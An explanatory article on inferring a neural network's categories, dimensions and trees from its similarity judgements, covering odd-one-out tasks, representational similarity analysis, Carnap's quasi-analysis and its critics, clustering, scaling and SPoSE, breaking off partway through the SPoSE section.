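# Recovering concept structure from a learned model's similarity judgements

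## What is recovered, from what, and how it can be checked

A similarity judgement is a decision about how alike two items are, or about which of several items are most alike. Psychologists have collected such judgements from people for decades, because most people cannot describe how they organise their knowledge but can easily say that a dog is more like a wolf than like a spoon. Researchers now apply the same method to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by training rather than by a programmer.

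If a network is given photographs of a dog, a wolf and a spoon and treats the dog and the wolf as the most similar pair, the spoon is the odd one out. One such choice reveals little, but millions of them show a pattern. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) generated 20 million such choices from VGG-16, an image classifier, and found that 70 properties, each with a weight for every image, could account for most of the pattern. Twelve people then looked at the images with high weights and labelled the properties, using terms such as "food-related", "round" and "green". The properties summarise the network's choices, which leaves open whether VGG-16 itself contains anything that corresponds to them and, if so, whether it uses it.

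### Where the judgements come from

VGG-16 can only sort images into 1,000 classes, so Mahner and colleagues calculated similarity judgements from its activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for an image. For each triplet of images, they calculated how similar each pair was and took the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. A judgement that researchers calculate from a model's activations in this way is a computed judgement.

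A prompted judgement is one the model outputs when asked. Language models and models that take both text and images can give these. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the odd-one-out question to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. A computed judgement stays close to the network's internals but depends on the researcher's choice of layer and formula. Prompting avoids that choice, but the judgement then depends on everything the model does between reading the question and answering it, so the question's wording can affect the result.

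The simplest format is the pair rating. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher can ask a language model how similar each pair of colours is and enter the answers in a similarity matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of items in a set. Ratings show how similar two items are, but comparing them requires that a rating of 6 mean the same thing each time.

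The odd-one-out task doesn't require people to rate similarity on a scale. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out that people may read a scale differently, and may not even have access to how similar two things seem to them. The third item also provides a context for the comparison. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk may be paired when the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. To build a similarity matrix, researchers take all the triplets containing a given pair of items and calculate the share in which the third item was picked as the odd one out.

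The task has two drawbacks. First, the number of triplets grows very fast with the number of objects. 1,854 objects give about 1.06 billion triplets, and Du and colleagues collected judgements on roughly 0.44% of them per model. Second, some triplets have no clear answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that cat, dog and candelabra is an easy triplet, but knife, table and candelabra is not. When 25 people answered each of 1,000 triplets, they disagreed so often that no method could predict more than about 67% of individual choices.

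Forced choice among candidates is a third format. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a cue word with 16 candidates and asked for the two most related to the cue. Over 313 trials for each cue, every other word in a 5,000-word vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. The researchers then compared cues by which words the model had picked for them. Two cues count as similar if the model picks the same words for both, even if it never picks one for the other.

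### The THINGS objects

Several of the studies share one set of items, *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019), which contains 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs, at least 12 for each concept. Hebart and colleagues began with about 40,000 American English words and kept the 8,671 nouns that people had rated as sufficiently concrete. They then removed, among others, people in particular roles (doctor), places one can move around in (garden), creatures that cannot be photographed (dragon) and objects that carry text (newspaper). After sorting out synonyms and double meanings, they had 3,228 concepts. They showed online workers a picture of each and dropped 1,374, mostly because the workers used a broader word than intended or could not agree on a name. The workers also helped to sort the objects into 27 broader categories, such as animal, food and furniture.

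Using THINGS as a shared set of objects makes results easier to compare, and 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that people made among these objects are public. But the set contains only concrete objects, so experiments on it cannot recover how a model organises abstract ideas such as debt or justice. The naming test also kept objects whose names people agree on, which may favour structures that people find easy to label.

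### Categories, dimensions and trees

Researchers look for three kinds of structure in similarity data. A category is a set of items that a method groups together, such as dog and wolf. A dimension is a graded property on which each item has a weight. For example, dog and wolf might have high weights on "animal-related", a leather glove a low weight, and a spoon a weight of zero. A tree is a set of nested categories. For example, dog joins wolf near the bottom, the pair joins other animals higher up, and the spoon joins them only near the root.

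The same judgements can often support all three forms. If dog and wolf are close, spoon and fork are close, and every other pair is far apart, one can report two categories, two dimensions or a tree with two branches. The form of the result therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of method. Even within one form, the data may fit several different structures. A structure is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the dimensions. The question of identifiability already arises for quasi-analysis, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for defining properties as classes of items, given only which items are similar.

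### Hidden states and features

A network processes an item in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. This list, or vector, of activations is the item's hidden state at that layer. In a language model, a word's hidden state also depends on the surrounding text, so a researcher must decide which text to supply. Schiekiera and colleagues tried several options, including averaging the word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences and using a single question about the word's meaning.

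Two formulas turn a pair of hidden states into a similarity. Suppose that a very small network holds (3, 4) for dog and (4, 3) for wolf. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

dog · wolf = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for both vectors here, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on direction and has a maximum of 1, when the vectors point the same way.

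The choice of formula can change which item is the odd one out. If the spoon is (12, 0), a vector of length 12, its dot product is 36 with the dog and 48 with the wolf. Both exceed the 24 between dog and wolf, so wolf and spoon become the most similar pair and the dog is the odd one out. The spoon's cosines are 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the wolf, both below the 0.96 between dog and wolf, so under cosines the spoon is again the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues used dot products. Muttenthaler and colleagues preferred cosines, which nearly always agreed with human choices at least as well as dot products did. In language models, hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes all their cosines high. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector first to reduce this effect.

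An internal feature is a property encoded in the hidden states, usually as a direction. Under what *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) calls the linear representation hypothesis, every hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions, with only a few nonzero weights. For example, the hidden state for "wolf" might be a large amount of an "animal" direction plus smaller amounts of "wild" and "grey". The network does not necessarily use every property encoded this way.

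Researchers often search for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In the form that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, none of them negative, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

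‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each column of the decoder is one feature direction. The list of features is longer than the hidden state because a layer may use overlapping directions to encode more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking for the inputs that activate it most, or by altering the hidden state along its direction and observing the effect.

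### Comparing two similarity matrices

Prompted judgements and hidden states come in different units and cannot be matched entry by entry. Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty when comparing brain recordings with computer models, because nobody knew which model unit belonged to which recording channel. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed building one similarity matrix from the brain recordings and another from the model, both over the same items, and comparing the matrices.

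Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of the two matrices. Each pair counts once, and the comparison of an item with itself drops out, so N items give N(N − 1)/2 entries. If x stands for the entries of one matrix and y for those of the other, with means x̄ and ȳ, the usual Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Some studies instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the entries. The invented example below has four items, which make six pairs. The ratings are a model's answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the cosines are computed from its hidden states.

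| Pair | Rating (x) | Cosine (y) | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| dog–spoon | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| dog–fork | 1 | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| wolf–spoon | 1 | 0.3 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| wolf–fork | 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| spoon–fork | 9 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The mean rating is 4 and the mean cosine is 0.4. The products of the paired deviations from these means sum to 6.0, and the squared deviations sum to 64 for the ratings and 0.64 for the cosines. The correlation is therefore r = 6.0 / √(64 × 0.64) = 0.94.

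This near-perfect correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between animals and cutlery. Among the four pairs of an animal and a piece of cutlery, the correlation is −0.45. The wolf is closer to the fork than to the spoon in the ratings, but closer to the spoon by cosine. So r can be high because both measures separate the same broad groups, even when they differ on the finer structure.

RSA also misses any change to the hidden states that leaves the similarity matrix the same, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) observes. For example, applying the same rotation to every hidden state changes the individual numbers but no dot product or cosine. Two networks can therefore reach r = 1 even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other.

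### Four checks, from weaker to stronger

The least demanding check is whether the recovered structure predicts judgements that the researcher held back when fitting it. In the odd-one-out task, guessing succeeds a third of the time, and the consistency of repeated answers sets the upper limit. A structure that comes close to this limit has captured a regularity in the judgements rather than noise. New triplets of familiar objects are an easier test than objects not used in the fitting. Success at either is not evidence of how the network works internally, and a different structure may predict just as well.

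A match with the hidden states connects the judgements to the network's internals. This is a real test for prompted judgements, because the answers could have followed some other pattern. For computed judgements, it is nearly circular if the comparison uses the same layer, because those hidden states produced the judgements. A match also needs a baseline, because language models learn from similar text and may all place dog near wolf. Agreement between a model's answers and its own hidden states is informative about that model in particular only if it goes beyond what other models' hidden states would predict.

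Agreement between whole matrices does not show which properties the network encodes. The next step is to compare each recovered category or dimension with features identified separately, for instance by an SAE, which is trained without similarity judgements. If an "animal-related" dimension has high weights on the same items that activate one feature, two independent methods have found the same property. A failure to match proves little if the SAE has split the property over several directions or missed it.

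None of this shows that the network uses the property. As Ku and colleagues point out, finding a pattern in a network's activations cannot establish that the pattern plays a causal part in behaviour. The strongest check is therefore to intervene on the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues, who describe their own analyses as correlational, propose changing or removing specific activations and testing whether the model's similarity judgements shift as predicted. If a researcher weakens an "animal" direction, the model should pair dog with wolf less often but still pair spoon with fork. Checking the unrelated pair matters because a clumsy change can damage all of the model's answers at once. Computed judgements need a different test, because altering the hidden states changes any similarity calculated from them by simple arithmetic. The researcher must instead look for an effect on something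 the network itself produces, such as the class it assigns to an image.

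## Defining categories from a bare similarity relation

The simplest similarity data are yes-or-no answers about whether each pair of items is similar, with no degrees or reasons. Starting with these data makes it easier to tell which problems come from similarity itself and which come from measuring it badly.

Carnap set out his method for defining properties from similarities alone in a 1922–23 manuscript, translated into English as *Quasi-analysis* (Carnap, 2022). He used a version of the method in his 1928 book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*), usually called the *Aufbau*, where the items compared are moments of a person's experience.

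### How quasi-analysis works

The method needs a similarity relation that is reflexive (every item is similar to itself) and symmetric (if A is similar to B, then B is similar to A). If a relation holds in one direction only, Carnap counts two items as similar whenever it holds in either direction. The relation need not be transitive. A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. One therefore cannot treat an item and everything similar to it as a property, because two of the item's neighbours may not be similar to each other.

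Carnap sets four requirements for the properties that the method assigns:

1. Two similar items share at least one property.
2. Two items that are not similar share no property.
3. Two items that are similar to exactly the same items have exactly the same properties.
4. No property is superfluous, so removing any one of them would break another requirement.

To meet these requirements, one first finds the similarity circles. A similarity circle is a set in which every two members are similar and every item outside the set is dissimilar to at least one member. Graph theorists call this a maximal clique. One then drops any circle whose similar pairs all occur in other circles that one keeps. The remaining circles are the properties.

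Carnap's example has twelve sounds, some single tones and some chords, built from the tones C, D, E, F, G and A. Two sounds are similar if they share a tone. The list of similar pairs yields seven circles. Five of them correspond to the tones C, D, F, G and A, and each contains exactly the sounds with its tone. The other two match no tone. One of these consists of the chords D-F-A, F-A, C-E-A and C-F. Every two of them share a tone, but no tone occurs in all four. Each pair in this circle also occurs in the circle for A, F or C, so the fourth requirement removes the circle.

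Quasi-analysis therefore recovers five of the six tones from the similarities alone. It misses E because every sound in the set that contains E also contains C. The sounds with E never form a circle of their own, and the chord C-E ends up with the same description as the single tone C.

### Three small cases

The successes and failures also appear with only three items. In the table, two items are similar if they share one of the features in brackets.

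| Items | Similar pairs | Similarity circles |
|---|---|---|
| Red square (red), red triangle (red, triangular), green triangle (triangular) | All except red square and green triangle | {red square, red triangle} and {red triangle, green triangle} |
| Red ball (red, round), orange (round, edible), chilli (red, edible) | All | {ball, orange, chilli} |
| Poodle (dog, animal), beagle (dog, animal), cat (animal) | All | {poodle, beagle, cat} |

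The method works on the coloured shapes. One circle contains the red things and the other contains the triangles. The method does not name the circles, so a person still has to look at the members of each and decide what they have in common.

The ball, the orange and the chilli form a single circle, although no feature belongs to all three. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such a group an imperfect community. Carnap's manuscript already contains the pattern, with letters instead of objects, as an example of a description that breaks the third requirement. All three items are similar to the same items, so under Carnap's rules they must have the same properties. By his standard, a description with three separate features adds information that is not in the list of similarities.

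With the animals, the method finds "animal" but loses "dog", because all the dogs belong to the larger class. Goodman called this the companionship difficulty, and it is also why the method lost the tone E.

The ball, orange and chilli produce the same similarities as the poodle, beagle and cat, because every pair within each set is similar. Three items with one common feature and no others would produce them too. Any method that uses only these similarities must give the same answer in all three cases, so it can be right about at most one.

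### When the method succeeds

Suppose that each item has at least one feature and that two items are similar exactly when they share one. The similarity circles then match the features if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **No companions.** No feature belongs only to items that all have some other feature as well.
- **No imperfect communities.** Whenever every two items in a group share a feature, some single feature belongs to the whole group.

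One can test for imperfect communities by taking features three at a time. For every three features, some single feature must belong to all the items that have at least two of the three. The ball, orange and chilli fail this test because each has two of the features "red", "round" and "edible", but no feature belongs to all three items.

The smallest possible imperfect community shows why three at a time is enough. If any one member is left out, the others share a feature. Leaving out three different members in turn therefore gives three features. Each member is left out at most once, so it has at least two of these features, and the test would already have detected the group.

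Carnap instead proved when his requirements have only one solution. A circle is indispensable if it contains a similar pair that occurs in no other circle. If the indispensable circles together contain every similar pair, they form the only solution. The twelve sounds meet this condition, but other lists do not.

Suppose that six items come in three pairs of opposites, A and A′, B and B′, C and C′, and that each item is similar to everything except its opposite. There are eight circles, one for each way of picking one item from every pair. The circles ABC, AB′C′, A′BC′ and A′B′C together contain all twelve similar pairs, and so do the other four. These two solutions are equally small and have no category in common. Carnap advises choosing the solution with the fewest properties and regards a tie as unimportant unless there are outside reasons to prefer one solution. But the choice matters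 to a researcher who wants to know which categories a model has.

A solution can be unique and still be wrong. In *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, Leitgeb (2008) gives an example with six items and three features. Items 1, 2 and 4 share one feature, items 2, 3 and 5 share a second, and items 4, 5 and 6 share a third. Items 2, 4 and 5 are also similar to one another, but each pair shares a different feature, so they form a fourth circle that matches no feature. The *Aufbau* keeps all circles at this step and therefore counts one property too many. The earlier manuscript's fourth requirement removes the extra circle and gives the right answer.

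Now suppose that items 2, 4 and 5 do share a fourth feature. The similar pairs stay the same, so they do not show which of these situations one is in. Keeping all the circles is now correct, and the fourth requirement deletes a real feature, even though the list passes Carnap's test for a unique solution.

### Replies to the objections

According to Leitgeb, Carnap knew about these problems but did not worry about them because he thought they arose only in exceptional cases. Leitgeb argues instead that a person is extremely likely to have experiences for which the method gives significantly wrong results, and that the problems remain even when the experiences are as varied as possible.

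The *Aufbau* also has a difficulty that the manuscript lacks. In the *Aufbau*, two experiences are similar if they contain qualities that are close enough, such as two nearby shades of red. A circle therefore stands for a small range of qualities, and Carnap narrows that range by looking at where circles overlap. But one experience can contain both a red patch and a loud noise, which makes two unrelated circles overlap by accident. Carnap therefore ignores relatively small overlaps, but Goodman and others showed that this rule sometimes fails.

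Leitgeb's main point is the more general one that no similarity relation that compares a fixed number of items at a time can encode all the information in a set of properties. This includes relations that compare three items, as the odd-one-out task does.

A model's odd-one-out choices usually can't identify its categories on their own, because there are far more possible lists of categories than possible records of choices. Ten items form 120 triplets. If a model picks one odd item from each, there are 3¹²⁰ possible records, which is fewer than 2¹⁹¹. The same ten items form 1,023 possible groups, any of which might be a category, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible lists of categories. If the list of categories determines the model's choices, nearly every list must produce the same record as some other list. To recover categories from triplets, a researcher has to rule out most of these lists beforehand,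 for instance by assuming that each item belongs to only a few categories.

Leitgeb describes two ways around the limit. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similarity relation that can apply to any number of items at once and contrast them with others. Under this relation, the ball, the orange and the chilli would not count as all alike in one respect. However, the number of groups doubles with each new item, so nobody could ask about every group of the 1,854 THINGS objects. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra's alternative uses numerical similarities and compares other kinds of things as well as the original items.

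Thomas Mormann defends quasi-analysis. In *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* he argues, against Goodman and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that similarity can be studied with mathematical precision. He draws items as points and joins similar ones with lines. Two items with exactly the same neighbours are indistinguishable in such a drawing, so he treats them as one. Elsewhere he compares the method to measurement. Numbers can represent the lengths of objects without being parts of them, and properties can represent a similarity relation in the same way. On this view Goodman's cases are much weaker objections, because the properties only have to reproduce the similarities.

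This defence is less useful for studying neural networks, because a network has internal features that exist whether or not anyone represents its judgements. A list of categories can reproduce every judgement while matching none of those features. The philosophical dispute also continues. Toader (2004), in *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, rejects both Goodman's and Mormann's interpretations and proposes another.

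### Could a model's judgements meet the conditions?

A researcher who applied quasi-analysis to a model would first have to choose a cut-off to turn graded similarities into yes-or-no answers. In the invented hidden states from the previous section, the cosine is 0.96 for dog and wolf, 0.8 for wolf and spoon, and 0.6 for dog and spoon. The same hidden states produce different circles depending on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the circles are {dog, wolf} and {spoon}. With 0.7, they are {dog, wolf} and {wolf, spoon}. With 0.5, all three items form one circle.

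After choosing a cut-off, the researcher can check from the judgements whether Carnap's requirements have a unique solution. Checking the conditions about companions and imperfect communities requires knowing the features, which are what the researcher is trying to find. The researcher could identify the features by another method first, but would then have less need of quasi-analysis.

We should also expect violations. Many ordinary categories are nested. Every dog is an animal, for example, so a model with a feature for each breaks the condition about companions. Broad features are worse, because if a model had a feature for "physical object", every two items in THINGS would share it and the whole set would be one circle. Leitgeb similarly criticises the *Aufbau*, where two experiences are similar if they share just one red spot in the same place. Degrees of similarity can distinguish a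 pair of dogs from a dog and a cat, although graded data have their own ambiguities.

### Starting from a table of attributes

Formal concept analysis avoids these problems by starting with more information, a table of which items have which attributes. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, explains that a concept in this method pairs a set of items (its extent) with a set of attributes (its intent). The attributes are exactly those that all the items share, and the items are exactly those that have all the attributes. The concepts form a lattice, a hierarchy in which a more general concept covers more items and requires fewer attributes.

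For the three animals, the method finds two concepts:

- {poodle, beagle, cat} with the attribute "animal"
- {poodle, beagle} with the attributes "animal" and "dog"

The method keeps the category of dogs within the category of animals. For the ball, orange and chilli, it finds separate concepts for the red, round and edible things. It also finds the group of all three, but with an empty set of attributes, which shows that no attribute is common to all three.

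The drawback is that somebody has to supply the table. Otsuka notes that deciding which attributes are relevant and which items have them often takes expert knowledge, and that extracting this knowledge was a major obstacle for early AI systems.

For a neural network, one can build the table from activations. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) give each image one of two attributes for every unit in the last hidden layer, depending on whether the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. This method uses activations instead of similarity judgements, so it is unavailable when a researcher can see only a model's answers. It also depends on the threshold, which they found difficult to choose.

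### Why similarity needs weights

Quasi-analysis starts from a given list of similar pairs. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that this list can't be produced by counting every definable property that two items share, because all pairs of distinguishable items then come out equally similar.

Two basic properties, "red" and "round", divide items into four types: red and round, red but not round, round but not red, and neither. With "and", "or" and "not", one can define a property for any selection of these types. Each type is either in the selection or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including one that applies to everything and one that applies to nothing.

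Now choose any two types. A property that applies to both must include those two and may or may not include each of the other two, which leaves 2² = 4 possibilities. A red round item and a red item that is not round share these four:

- red
- red or round
- red or not round
- the property that applies to everything

A red round item and an item that is neither red nor round also share four:

- red if and only if round
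- red or not round
- round or not red
- the property that applies to everything

Łukaszyk (2020), in *Four Cubes*, gives the general formula. With n basic properties there are 2ⁿ types, and the number of properties that cover r types and apply to p given items of different types is the binomial coefficient

C(2ⁿ − p, r − p)

For n = 2 and p = 2, the formula gives 1, 2 and 1 for r = 2, 3 and 4, a total of 4. The formula does not depend on which items one picks, so by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

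Watanabe's remedy was to weight the properties, so that "red" counts for more than "red if and only if round". Łukaszyk finds this unconvincing because the theorem does not supply the weights. But the theorem is useful here because it shows that the weights in similarity judgements must come from somewhere other than logic.

In a 1972 essay, Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He argued that saying two things are similar tells us very little until we say in what respect. Once we have said that both are red, calling them similar adds nothing.

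Edmund Husserl had made a similar objection before Carnap wrote his manuscript. A red triangle resembles a red square in one way and a green triangle in another, and Husserl asked what distinguishes the two groups of similar things. If the answer is only that the members of each group are similar, one has to ask again in what respect, and so on without end. Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, applies this objection to convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network. Lopes concludes that such networks can at best approximate concepts unless something else supplements them.

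Quasi-analysis is a partial answer, because it separates the red things from the triangles by membership alone. This works only when the memberships differ in the right way, as the other small cases show. Lopes's question is also broader, because an observer may be able to tell two categories apart even if similarity cannot explain what gives them their content.

The weights matter in practice too. One of the simplest formulas that Otsuka describes measures how far apart two items a and b are:

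d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

Here xᵢ is an item's value on property i and wᵢ is the weight of that property. The ball, orange and chilli each score 1 or 0 for red, round and edible. If each property has a weight of 1, every pair is 2 apart and there is no odd one out. Doubling the weight of "edible" leaves the orange and chilli 2 apart but puts the ball 3 away from both, so the ball is the odd one out. Doubling the weight of "red" instead makes the orange the odd one out.

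A natural reply to Watanabe and Goodman is that a model learns during training to give some differences between items more weight than others. Its similarity judgements therefore do not count every definable property equally, and researchers can collect them without first specifying the respect in which the items are to be compared.

This is a good answer to the ugly duckling theorem, but for computed judgements the researcher still affects the weighting by choosing a similarity formula. Hirth and Hanika assigned 100,000 test images to whichever class had weights closest to the image's activations. For one network, ResNet152V2, these assignments matched the network's own classifications 99.9% of the time with straight-line distance, but only 31.4% with cosine similarity.

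The reply also leaves open Goodman's question about the respects in which two things are similar. If a model treats the orange and the chilli as similar, the judgement does not show whether this is because both are edible, both are plants or people often mention them together. A researcher can guess by looking at many judgements, but several sets of properties and weights may fit them equally well.

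The reply also does not establish that the weights stay constant across pairs. Even with constant weights, the ball can match the chilli on colour while the orange matches it on edibility, which produces an imperfect community. If the weights also change with the pair, there may be no single set of weighted properties that fits all the judgements. People seem to change which properties they compare when the third item in a triplet changes, and a language model's answers can shift with the task. Testing the same pair with several different third items can reveal such changes, but it does not identify the property behind each choice.

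## Turning graded similarities into spaces, trees and dimensions

Graded similarities contain more information than a list of similar pairs, and several methods can turn them into a readable structure. Each method assumes a form, such as points in a space or branches of a tree, and looks for the structure of that form that best fits the similarities, though even the best fit may be poor.

### Items as points in a space

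Multidimensional scaling represents items as points and puts similar items close together. It starts from a table of dissimilarities d(i, j). If xᵢ is the position of item i, a simple version of the method minimises

Σ (d(i, j) − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)²

over all pairs, where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two points. A program starts from an arbitrary arrangement and moves the points until the sum stops falling. In the 1960s Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed a version that tries to match only the order of the dissimilarities, from the closest pair to the most distant.

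*Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* gives a typical example. Sixteen people looked at arrays in which one object differed from the rest and pressed a key to show which side it was on. The researchers measured the dissimilarity of two objects as 1 divided by the response time, so pairs that people told apart quickly count as far apart. Scaling turned the dissimilarities of all 496 pairs among 32 objects into a two-dimensional map.

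The shape of such a map can be informative. Ku and colleagues describe how people and language models rate the similarity of musical notes. The ratings fall as the interval between two notes widens, but rise again at the octave. A helix fits this pattern better than a straight line, which would put the octave farther away than every note in between. On a helix, notes an octave apart can sit above each other on successive turns.

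### Items in a tree

Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own group. It merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances and repeats until one group is left. These merges form a tree, in which the height of each branch point is the distance at which two groups merged. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of brain-imaging research, describes both clustering and multidimensional scaling as exploratory tools for visualising similarity data.

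A tree fits the data exactly only if they obey the ultrametric inequality. For any three items,

d(a, c) ≤ max[d(a, b), d(b, c)]

This means the two largest of the three distances are equal. For example, a dog and a wolf might be 1 apart and each 5 from a spoon. If this holds for every three items, exactly one tree reproduces the distances.

But the algorithm returns a tree whether or not the data have one. Suppose four grey patches have lightness 0, 10, 21 and 33, and their dissimilarity is the difference in lightness. The patches lie on a line, with no branches. One common version of the algorithm, average linkage, defines the distance between two groups as the average dissimilarity over all pairs with one member from each group. It merges the first two patches at a distance of 10, the last two at 12 and the two pairs at 22. The resulting tree looks like a dark category and a light category,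 although the third patch is closer to the second than to the fourth.

Another version, single linkage, uses the distance between the closest members of two groups. With the same patches, it joins the third patch to the first two at a distance of 11 and the fourth at 12, so the light category disappears.

A researcher can check a tree by correlating the heights at which items join with the original distances. The correlation is 0.63 for the average-linkage tree above, even though the patches have no tree structure. The researcher therefore needs to compare the tree's fit with that of other forms, such as a line, before treating its branches as a model's categories.

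### Items with shared features

A tree also can't contain two categories that overlap unless one is inside the other. Additive clustering, which Shepard and Phipps Arabie published in 1979, removes this restriction. It treats similarity as a weighted sum of shared features:

s(i, j) = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is 1 if item i has feature k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the feature's nonnegative weight. The similarity of two items is the sum of the weights of the features they share. Some versions add the same constant to every pair's similarity.

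Shepard and Arabie applied the method to judgements about the digits 0 to 9. The resulting groups included {2, 4, 8}, the powers of two, and {6, 7, 8, 9}, the large digits. A tree could not represent both groups, because they partly overlap at 8.

This freedom makes the search much harder. There are too many possible groups for a program to try every combination, so it may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The features are also all-or-nothing, so a leather glove must count as either fully "animal-related" or not animal-related at all.

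### Tversky's objections to distance

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements break the rules of distance. Distance is symmetric, but people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. More generally, ratings tended to be higher when the less prominent item came first.

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so going from a to c through b can't be shorter than going directly. Tversky's counterexample was Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

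Tversky proposed to compare features instead. If A and B are the features of items a and b, his contrast model gives

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that both items have, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. Suppose f is 4 for the features North Korea and China share, 2 for those only North Korea has and 6 for those only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, while China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. The two values differ because α is larger than β, which gives more weight to the features that only the first item has.

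Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson raised another objection in 1986. In a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, apart from ties. But in judgements about fruit, the word "fruit" was the nearest neighbour of almost every particular fruit. A space needs many dimensions to allow this.

Defenders of spatial models have an answer to each point. The triangle inequality is the easiest to defend. Dissimilarities of 2, 2 and 9 violate it, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it. Rating scales usually have no natural zero, so adding a constant is consistent with the ratings, and Tversky himself accepted that such data can't easily refute the inequality.

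To explain asymmetry, Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that similarity depends on both the distance between two items and how crowded the space is around each. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from the individual items, for instance because people give some responses more readily than others, while the underlying similarity is symmetric. Both accounts keep the space but need more than distance to predict the judgements.

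Researchers who study neural networks can easily overlook this problem, because similarities computed as dot products or cosines are always symmetric. The odd-one-out task can't show an asymmetry either, because the items in a pair have no order. Only a prompted comparison that names one item first could reveal it, and only if the researcher asks in both orders and keeps the answers separate.

### Why the axes of a space carry no meaning

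Even if a space fits perfectly, its axes need not correspond to anything. Suppose that a dog is at (1, 0) and a hammer at (0, 1). It is tempting to call the first axis "animal" and the second "tool". Turning both points anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives the following:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Hammer | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Dog · hammer | 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
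| Dog · dog | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Hammer · hammer | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The dog now has equal weights on both axes, and the labels no longer make sense. But every dot product is the same as before. This holds for any rotation. If Q is the matrix that performs it, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and

(Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y

Rotating the axes doesn't change dot products, so it doesn't change distances or cosines, which depend only on dot products. Similarities therefore provide no basis for choosing one rotation of the axes over another, and in 50 dimensions the axes can be rotated through 1,225 independent angles.

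The axes have no meaning without added constraints. For example, requiring weights to be non-negative rules out the rotation above, which gives the hammer a weight of −0.71.

### SPoSE

Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) adds this constraint and a preference for small weights. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* uses this method. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) also used it, in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, to look for the "core dimensions" by which people make sense of objects.

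Each object i has a list xᵢ of weights, none of them negative, and the similarity Sᵢⱼ of two objects is the dot product of their lists. For a triplet of objects i, j and k, the model assumes that people choose i and j as the most similar pair with probability

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

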